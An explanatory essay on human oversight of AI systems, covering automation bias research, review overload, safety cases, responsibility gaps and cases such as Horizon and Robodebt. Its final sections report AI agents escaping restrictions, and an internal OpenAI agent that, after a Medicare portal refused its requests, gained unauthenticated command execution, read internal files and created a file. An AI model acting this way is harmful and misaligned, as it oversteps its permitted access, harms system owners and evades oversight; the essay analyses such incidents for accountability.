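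Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

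The EU postponed Article 14 and other duties, so Article 14 applies to credit scoring and hiring only from 2 December 2027, and to high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws from 2 August 2028. A provider can easily add a stop button, but it is harder to ensure that people press it at the right time.

### When an overseer adds errors

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 wrong. An overseer reviews them all and corrects 30 of the 50 errors, but she also overrides 5 percent of the 950 correct decisions, or about 48. Together with the 20 errors she missed, that makes about 68 errors, compared with 50 without her.

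To do any good, she has to override fewer than 30 of the 950 correct decisions, or about 3.2 percent. In general, let e be the share of decisions that the system gets wrong, c the share of wrong decisions that the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct decisions that she overrides. She reduces the number of errors only if

e × c > (1 − e) × f.

This amounts to saying that more than half of her overrides must be right. In the example, only 30 out of about 77 are.

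This gets harder as the system improves. If it gets only 10 decisions out of 1,000 wrong and she still catches 60 percent of them, she reduces the total number of errors only if she overrides fewer than 6 of the 990 correct decisions, or about 0.6 percent. She may also catch a smaller share, since people tend to miss things they rarely see. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered pictures for tools. Participants missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in a hundred did.

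Counting errors gives them all the same weight. Suppose each of the system's 50 errors is a missed cancer, and each mistaken override leads to a needless scan. If a missed cancer counts as 10 units of harm and a needless scan as 1, the overseer reduces the total harm from 500 units to about 247. She is then well worth having, even though the number of errors has gone up.

### Automation bias

People often follow an automated system even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. The Straits Times' *Why it’s hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions drivers who followed their navigation systems into rivers. It also describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30 percent of people let a semi-autonomous car crash into an object on the road.

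In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and rate on a standard scale how suspicious each one looked. With each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

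| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of the suggestions exactly. But the gap is too large to be easily explained by difficulty alone. Experience helped, though even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions.

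People also make the opposite mistake. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) cites earlier research that found people often use an algorithm less after seeing it make an error. Schmidt and Blatt cite work by Mark Steyvers and Aakriti Kumar that traces both mistakes to users' incomplete or distorted picture of how the system works. An overseer who makes both mistakes will have a low c and a high f.

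The broadest evidence comes from *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with an AI system did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do worse than its better member when the task was to make a decision, while results were more favourable when the task was to create something, such as a text. Working together usually improved on the better member's performance when that member was the human, but usually worsened it when that member was the system.

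The systems in these experiments are now old, and the averages cover very different tasks. But we should expect the last result, because when a system makes few mistakes, an overseer who is worse at the task has many more chances to change a right answer to a wrong one than to correct an error.

### Do explanations help people notice errors?

Explaining each output might help the overseer tell when the system is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2018; final version 2021) tested a simple form of this. Across several experiments, about 3,800 people recruited online predicted the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some saw the model's formula, while others saw only its predictions. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment.

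People who saw the two-fact formula were better at working out what the model would predict, but they didn't follow its predictions more closely. The experiments also included a few odd apartments, such as one with a single bedroom and three bathrooms, whose prices the model got badly wrong. People who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting these mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them and drew their attention away from the apartments' odd features.

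In another study from 2021, *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance test. The advice improved their results, but explanations did not improve them further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues also found no significant difference between experiments that gave people explanations and those that did not.

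In the husky experiment with LIME, fewer students trusted the bad classifier after they had seen its explanations, but they were judging the classifier as a whole, from ten examples with an obvious shared clue. An overseer has to judge individual outputs, and she can't tell whether one is right from an explanation that shows the system relying on sensible features.

Explanations may help more when they make an answer easy to check. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues asked people to find the exit of a maze with advice from an AI system. In hard mazes, people relied less on wrong advice when an explanation made checking the route much quicker than finding one. This fits the other results, since a formula for apartment prices doesn't make it easier to find out what a particular apartment is worth. A chatbot's link to a source can also make an answer easier to check, if the user follows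 it.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave tested how people use a chatbot's answers. They call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for themselves. They say this differs from using a calculator because the user gives up judging the result as well as working it out.

In three experiments, a total of 1,372 participants attempted seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. Participants could consult a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short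 rationale.

The first experiment had 359 participants. Those without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. Those with one got 71 percent right when it was correct and 31.5 percent when it was wrong. They chose to consult it on just over half of the puzzles and followed about 80 percent of the wrong answers it gave them.

The participants had some reason to follow the chatbot. It was right about half of the time, slightly more often than people working alone, and most participants had probably found chatbots more accurate than that in ordinary use. With the chatbot available, they got about 51 percent of the puzzles right. Their confidence is harder to defend, because it averaged 77 percent with the chatbot and 65 percent without it, and did not fall significantly as the number of wrong answers rose.

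In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among participants who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit correctly answered 12 percent of the puzzles it got wrong, and those without the limit correctly answered 20 percent. In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode 42.3 percent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 percent among participants without pay or feedback.

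We can use these figures to estimate when such people would be useful overseers. Rearranging the earlier formula shows that overriding reduces errors only if the system's error rate is above f / (f + c), which the last column below gives. This threshold assumes that everyone who rejected a wrong answer then found the right one, which is too generous.

| Participants who consulted the chatbot | Wrong answers overridden | Right answers overridden | Overriding helps if the system's error rate is above |
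|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 27% |
| Third experiment, no pay or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 38% |
| Third experiment, pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 16% |

If the chatbot had been wrong only 5 percent of the time, all three groups would have done better by always following it. But the rates might change with a more accurate chatbot, and trained staff might spot mistakes better than people solving puzzles for a few cents.

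Training alone is not enough, though. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a course on using AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors averaged 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the other half.

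GPT-4o dates from 2024, and models from 2026 make far fewer mistakes on puzzles like these. Their answers are more useful, but the errors overseers need to find are rarer and perhaps subtler. Neither study tested whether explanations help, because Shaw and Nave's chatbot always gave one and Qazi and colleagues varied only the errors.

Overseers may also lose the skills they need. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 paper in which Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had begun using AI to find growths in the colon. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found a growth that could become cancer fell from 28 percent before the AI arrived to 22 percent after. Because the study compared two periods, something other than the AI may have caused part of the fall. The Straits Times suggests learning from airlines, which face a similar problem. They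 train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then.

### More work than people can review

Experiments usually give people plenty of time for a few cases, but at work, AI systems can increase the number of cases people have to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a software company whose head of technology set out in June 2025 to double engineers' output with AI. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which another developer normally reads before the company adopts it.

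By April 2026 AI tools had written most of the code, and the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. The number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median size of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
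| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people did more careful reviewing, but the number that no person had reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

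He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The company accepted about the same share of changes as before, and the share that developers later had to undo fell slightly. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed yet and code that works but is hard to maintain. Reviewers still examined AI-written code, which drew about 9 percent more human comments than other code and took about 20 percent longer to get from its first human review to acceptance.

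The study covers only one company, which is unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and sets no limit on spending for them. Still, it shows how a person can remain formally in charge while checking less and less. Amazon has reportedly required senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, according to The Straits Times. Such a rule gives the reviewing to experienced engineers, but it also adds to their backlog unless they get more time.

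### Checking a sample

Suppose an overseer has six hours for 600 decisions, and a proper check takes six minutes. She can spend 36 seconds on each decision, or properly check a random 60. If the system gets 5 percent wrong, there are 30 errors, and her sample will contain about three. Her checks won't help the people affected by the other 27. But if a software update raises the error rate to 15 percent, she will find about nine errors, which is a strong sign that something has changed. If she spends 36 seconds on each decision instead, she might miss both the errors and the change.

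Random sampling therefore works well for monitoring a system but does little to protect individuals. It is better suited to decisions that people can correct later, such as refusing a loan, than to a decision to operate on a patient that night.

An organisation can also give more human review to the cases most likely to need it. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, the AI system's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a mammogram. Final results in 2026 showed that about 1.6 cancers per 1,000 women were diagnosed between screenings in the AI group, compared with about 1.8 in the group where two radiologists read every mammogram. The difference may be due to chance, but the AI group did no worse with far less reading. This approach depends on the score being informative. If the system gives a low risk score to a kind of cancer it can't recognise, women with that cancer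 will get less attention.

An independent audit can test the overseers as well as the system. Airports do something similar when they insert pictures of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff see. An auditor could plant wrong outputs among an overseer's cases and record how many the overseer catches and how many correct outputs she rejects. This would give the hospital its own values for c and f, so it wouldn't have to guess them from experiments on other people. But an audit covers only a particular period, and auditors depend on the organisation for access.

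### Safety cases

An organisation can also examine the whole system before deploying it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power have long used safety cases. For the ward's system, the main claim might be that using it harms fewer patients than ordinary care. Narrower claims, each with its own evidence, would support the main one, for instance that nurses notice when a sensor fails. A critic can then challenge a particular claim or point out that it has no evidence.

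*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers make arguments for the safety of the most capable AI models, though it described the methods as still at an early stage. Developers of weaker models could argue that their models are not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Developers of much more dangerous models would have to argue that their safeguards work or that the models would not use their capabilities to cause one.

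OpenAI took up the idea of safety cases on 28 September 2026, after its agents had repeatedly escaped its restrictions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that structured safety documentation should be required to continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a very capable model learns from rewards. It regards full safety cases as a goal to work towards, and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation.

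In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the Chinese journalist 卜 (Bu) describes OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. Someone outside the group that writes the safety case must look for flaws in it and write a dissent report, which the training team must answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check the claims.

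The automatic pause is a sensible answer to automation bias, because the system stops if a tired or overloaded overseer does nothing. The three leaders' vetoes may add less protection than they seem to, because the leaders all read the same documents and work for the same company, so they may well miss the same fatal flaw. If each had an even chance of spotting it, independently of the others, at least one would do so 87.5 percent of the time, but shared blind spots would lower that figure.

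A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the people who prepared the Nimrod's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the dangers that caused the fire. OpenAI's dissent report addresses this weakness if its writer can safely be unpopular.

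In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi was unsure whether OpenAI's plan would be enough but thought it would be far ahead of current practice if fully carried out. In November, OpenAI itself reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next.

OpenAI's proposal is about training powerful models, and a safety case for the ward's system would be much simpler. The table compares safety cases with the other ways of checking such a system.

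| Method | What it is good at finding | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every output | Errors that someone can correct before they do harm | Rare or subtle errors, and most errors when there is too little time |
| Checking a random sample | Changes in the error rate | Most individual errors |
| Independent audit | Weaknesses in the system and its overseers, including bias against a group | Problems that arise after the audit |
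| Safety case | Claims without evidence, before anyone uses the system | Dangers that nobody thought of |

### False comfort

Ben Green thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 such policies with the evidence on how people use algorithms. He argues that people mostly can't do what these policies require, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms because the presence of a person reassures everyone. He argues that they also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to that person. The Straits Times similarly warns that the illusion of human control can be more dangerous than its clear absence.

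Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that using one is appropriate at all and to give evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the justification and reject it.

Some of the replies accept much of his evidence. Johann Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that lawmakers should design oversight assuming that overseers may be incompetent or biased, for example by having several people decide together and others review their decisions. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price (2023) reply in *Humans in the Loop* that besides correcting errors, a person can slow a process down, keep things running when the system fails, or treat the people affected with respect. These are real benefits, but an agency that uses human overseers for these reasons should say so,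 and not tell the public that they are there to catch mistakes.

Green's argument is stronger against having someone approve every output than against having someone review the cases that people complain about. Suppose that people appeal 100 of the system's 1,000 decisions, and that 30 of those 100 are wrong. The overseer from the earlier example still catches 60 percent of errors and overrides 5 percent of correct decisions. She now corrects 18 errors and adds three or four, so the total number of errors falls from 50 to about 35. She is no more accurate than before, but errors are more common among the appealed decisions, and the people who appeal may also give her facts that the system never had.

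However, appeals won't reveal every kind of error. A person who wrongly gets a loan has no reason to complain, and a patient whom the system wrongly rates as low-risk may not know that it rated her. To find these errors, the bank and the hospital still need to check a sample of decisions.

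## Who is responsible for a decision that no one could check?

Suppose the ward's system recommends sending a patient home, a doctor with 20 seconds for each case approves the recommendation, and the patient dies that night. Nobody can tell from the network's weights why it made the mistake. The hospital had tested the system on its own patients, and the developers could not have predicted this error. The patient's family may want someone to blame, and they need to know what happened and whether anyone owes them compensation.

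### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually held that a person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew what she was doing. Most people would not blame a driver who hits a cyclist during his first seizure, since he cannot control the car, or a nurse who injects the wrong drug from a bottle the factory mislabelled, since she does not know what is in it. They would blame a driver who knew about his seizures and drove anyway, or a nurse who gave the wrong drug because she never read the label. Ignorance excuses a person only if she had no good opportunity to find out.

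In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) explains how these conditions normally apply to machines. The manufacturer tells the operator what the machine will do, which puts the operator in control of it. If someone burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is responsible, because everybody knows what candles do. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles are not supposed to do that. Sometimes nobody is responsible and society bears the cost, as when a technician on Earth loses a vehicle on Mars because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute radio delay.

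### Matthias's argument

Matthias argues that machines that learn don't fit this scheme. He imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog. The dog tries out different ways of walking, finds that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. The parents only switched the dog on, and the programmers never wrote a rule about galloping, because the dog learned to gallop in the apartment.

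He expects more and more cases in which nobody had enough control over a harm to be responsible for it. A machine that learns by trial and error while in use has to make some errors. People often can't supervise it, because it works too fast or has information they lack, or because its owners bought it for places with no expert. He also thinks most people won't want to give up what these machines can do. He calls this lack of a responsible person the responsibility gap, and thinks it would be unjust to close it by blaming the manufacturer or the operator anyway.

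Unlike the robot dog, the ward's system keeps the same weights between updates. This hardly weakens the argument, because the developers still can't predict which patients the system will get wrong.

Another of his examples is less convincing. Researchers developed a program to find lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist, and they designed it to give more false alarms so that it would miss fewer cancers. Matthias says they can't justly be held responsible when it diagnoses cancer in a healthy person, because they did the best they could. But they knew this would happen to some people and chose to accept it. If their choice was reasonable, they are blameless because they chose well, not because nobody was in control. A surgeon is blameless for the same reason when a well-judged operation fails.

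### Is there really a gap?

Many critics argue that people are responsible for deciding to use the machine. A hospital can't predict which patients its system will misjudge, but it can estimate how many and take that figure into account when deciding whether to use the system. Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote, saying that knowing that 97 percent of lifts work within 1 percent of their best performance does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. This sets too high a standard. A drug company that knows its product will damage the liver of one patient in 10,000, but not which patient, is still responsible for deciding to sell the drug and for warning doctors. In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without properly advertising their dangers.

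The reply is weaker when nobody had measured that kind of harm. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow discussed weapons that choose their own targets. A commander who fires ordinary artillery accepts a known risk that it will miss, but Sparrow thought that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to hold the commander responsible for its choices. However, a commander who could have had the weapon tested and didn't bother is like the nurse who never read the label.

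Responsibility can also be shared. In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", which is that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The ward might have this problem if a developer knew that the system does badly with kidney patients and a manager knew that the ward has many of them, but neither told the other. Neither would have known enough to foresee the death, but the hospital as an organisation could have known enough if it had made sure that somebody asked.

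Someone can also accept responsibility in advance. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a person of high enough rank could agree to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. This would give the victims someone to turn to, and it might make that person more careful about using the weapon. But a promise can create a duty to pay or resign more easily than it can create guilt. If a general accepts responsibility for a robot and it then does something no one could have foreseen, he owes the victims something, but the robot's act doesn't make his own conduct any worse.

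Daniel Tigard denied in 2021 that technology creates a special responsibility gap, partly because responsibility among people is already varied and often unclear. A head surgeon can't predict what each of her assistants will do, and an experienced doctor can't always say why she suspected an infection. It is therefore unfair to compare machines with an idealised human decision-maker. Still, an assistant can answer for a careless mistake and a program can't, so the responsibility of the people who chose and supervised the program matters more.

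### Blame, liability and repair

Part of this disagreement comes from using the word "responsibility" for several things. Blaming someone means judging that she did wrong, which requires that she had control and knowledge. Liability is a legal duty to compensate, and it does not always depend on fault. In English law, for example, a person who keeps a tiger generally has to pay for the harm it does, however good the cage was and even though nobody can predict exactly what a tiger will do. Institutions can also have a duty to find out what happened, explain it, correct the decision if possible, and change whatever caused it.

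Matthias says he will mostly treat moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Even if nobody deserves blame for the patient's death, the hospital can investigate it and pay compensation. That may not satisfy people who want someone punished when nobody deserves it, a problem that John Danaher, writing about robots in 2016, called the "retribution gap". Their frustration is real, but punishing someone who doesn't deserve it would be worse.

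*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that the word "autonomous" helps institutions avoid responsibility. Engineers call a system autonomous if it works without someone directing each step. Philosophers who follow Kant use the word for a being that can give itself moral laws, which no current AI system can do. If a company says that its autonomous agent deleted a database, people may overlook that somebody gave the agent permission to delete things. Similarly, after its website's chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement discounts, Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this defence and ordered the airline to compensate the passenger.

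Medsker and Virmani also say that no individual fully controls what such agents do, which sounds like Matthias's view. The two claims are compatible if people are responsible for the permissions they grant and the checks they leave out, even when they could not have foreseen each action.

### The moral crumple zone

When an institution does look for someone to blame, it can most easily find the person who was nearest to the machine. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called this position the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the human operator of an automated system may similarly take the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system fails. The Straits Times cites her idea and adds that blaming the person who made the final decision may do nothing to improve a badly designed system.

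In 2018, a self-driving test car belonging to Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, and the operator in this car, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

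Vasquez was partly to blame, since watching the road was her job. But federal investigators criticised Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Experiments have found that people's attention lapses when they oversee a mostly reliable machine for hours, so anyone who designs such a job can expect this to happen.

The doctor on the ward has a better excuse than Vasquez, because 20 seconds per patient gave her very little control. A hospital that expects her to approve patients that quickly has in effect decided that nobody will check them, and should answer for that decision.

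### When courts presume that the computer is right

A person accused on the basis of a computer's output may be the only one who doubts that output. From 1999 the British Post Office installed Horizon, accounting software supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, had to make up any shortfall that Horizon showed. The Post Office accused many of them of stealing the money and often prosecuted them itself. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), more than 900 subpostmasters were reportedly convicted on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015.

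One of Horizon's faults came to light in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. The screen seemed to have frozen while a subpostmaster was recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, so she kept pressing the Enter key. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, and her branch appeared to be £24,000 short. She could see at once that the figure was absurd. Someone who noticed a smaller discrepancy only at the end of the month would have had no evidence except the shortfall itself.

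Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer's record in an English court had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, a body that recommends legal reforms, advised Parliament to repeal this section without replacing it. The commission thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by someone entering wrong data. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sums up the law since 2000 as "the computer is always right", because courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

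A defendant can challenge the presumption by showing only that the software may not have been working correctly, and the prosecution must then prove that it was. Most subpostmasters could not do even this, because Fujitsu held the error logs and the detailed transaction data. Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, told a jury in 2010 that she had not stolen £74,000 and that Horizon might be at fault. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data but did not get all they wanted. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant.

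Horizon's faults became clear only after 555 claimants sued the Post Office together. In 2019 a High Court judge found that the early version of Horizon had not been "remotely robust", and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the subpostmasters knowing. According to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*, the Post Office spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that Horizon was to blame.

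The Post Office had reason for suspicion long before that. According to Mayer Brown, there were 90 convictions in the eleven years before 1999, about eight a year, and more than 50 a year afterwards. The increase could mean that Horizon was exposing thieves who would once have escaped notice, or that it was reporting shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office could have compared the cases to find out, but a single defendant knew only about her own.

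As with the ward's alarms, even a very low error rate would not have been enough to show that a given shortfall was theft. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 sets of accounts a year, and the software creates a false shortfall in one set out of 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If theft causes another 36, a quarter of all shortfalls are false. A court that presumes the computer was working does not consider how often theft is the cause of a shortfall.

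Courts overturned some of the convictions, and an Act of Parliament quashed most of the rest on 24 May 2024. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. Sarah Sackman, a justice minister, told Computer Weekly that accepting digital evidence with "no questions asked" could devastate people's lives. The call for evidence, which did not itself change the law, closed on 15 April 2025. The ministry promised only to publish a summary of the responses "in due course", so the outcome remains uncertain.

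Another reform may make faults harder to find. Solicitors Journal's *AI to transform police disclosure process* reports that police in England and Wales will use AI to sort and summarise the material they collect in investigations. This could help in fraud cases, some of which involve over four million documents. But defendants often depend on this material to find weaknesses in the case against them. If the software misses an email about a known bug, the defence may never learn it exists.

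### A simple rule that was wrong

An automated system can do serious harm without being opaque. Horizon was a large program that few people could inspect, but Australia's Robodebt scheme did similar damage with a calculation that anyone could do on paper. The government used the scheme between 2015 and 2019 to claim back welfare payments. A computer divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight, although the law based payments on what they had actually earned in each one.

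Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. To keep the numbers simple, say her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight. She correctly reports no income while she is unemployed. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 a fortnight, so the computer calculates that the government overpaid her by A$200 in each fortnight she claimed, and bills her for A$2,600 that she doesn't owe.

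She would have to find payslips that might be several years old to dispute the debt. The government wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people in this way.

Officials had the knowledge and control to stop the scheme years before it ended, so Matthias's gap does not appear here. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law. Tribunal members later ruled against it in individual cases, but the department neither appealed nor stopped using it. In 2023 a royal commission, Australia's highest form of public inquiry, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

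A readable rule made it easier for lawyers and journalists to show what was wrong, but it did not protect the people who received the letters as long as the department could treat its own calculation as correct. Like the subpostmasters, they had to disprove a debt without the records they needed.

### Proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires a party who calls an expert to show that the testimony will help the court, that it is based on enough facts, that the expert's methods are reliable, and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. A party might avoid this test by offering a program's output without an expert. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) says that a party who offers an AI-generated estimate of damages usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic.

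Proposed Rule 707 would close this loophole by holding machine output to the same standard as an expert's testimony. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the rules, gives the example of a witness who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system and has no idea how it works. The program itself can't be cross-examined as an expert could.

The first draft, published in August 2025, applied to all "machine-generated" evidence. After many people called this too broad, the committee rewrote the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. The new draft would require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its output, and allow other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The other side would also get advance notice.

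According to the committee's notes, if nobody can explain how a system reached a result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been established. The party offering the output can overcome this if an expert explains how the system was trained and shows, for instance with validation studies, that its error rate is low. The committee also tells judges to consider whether the tests resembled the present case and whether independent evaluators had access to the system. This approach is close to computational reliabilism, with the important addition that someone has to defend the evidence against an opponent.

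Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argues that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable machine evidence. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports worries that the cost of experts would favour rich litigants and that lawyers would use hearings to delay cases. Some commentators also told the committee that there was no problem to solve yet. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that parties were already offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

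The rule is not in force. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technical experts in the autumn instead of publishing its new draft for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

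Even if the new draft survives, it might not cover a case like Horizon. It defines artificial intelligence as a system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and accounting software that adds up a branch's takings arguably does none of these. The committee had good reason to narrow the rule, but faulty ordinary software can also lead courts to imprison innocent people.

### An agent in the Medicare portal

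AI agents raise a further difficulty because they can do harm before anyone sees an output. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when it reached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal refused some of its requests. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It found a way to run instructions on the server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files, and created a small test file.

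OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But the people affected did not find out for a long time.

| Date in 2026 (Australia) | What happened |
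|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal, and nobody notices |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for security tips |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the incident |
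| 24 September | The government announces it |

Nobody at OpenAI had told the agent to break in, and probably nobody knew that it had. On the day itself, this looks like the situation Matthias anticipated, in which an agent acts outside its creator's "observation horizon" and the creator might not learn of a fault until much later. But OpenAI had partly set that horizon itself when it decided to run an agent without the usual safeguards and let it reach other people's servers. Even without predicting this particular break-in, it could have restricted the agent to approved websites, or had software raise an alarm when an agent tried to run commands on an outside server.

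In OpenAI's defence, the danger was less obvious in June than it became in July, when its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. That attack led the company to review "billions" of runs, far more than people could read, and it found the Medicare incident during that review. It is understandable that staff missed one run among so many, but the number is also a reason not to start them without automatic checks.

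There is no responsibility gap after 12 August, because OpenAI knew what had happened and could have told the Australian government that day. It waited another 29 days, more than a third of the 83 days between the break-in and the email. Even if it needed time to confirm the details, it could have sent a short warning first, since others might have been using the same weakness.

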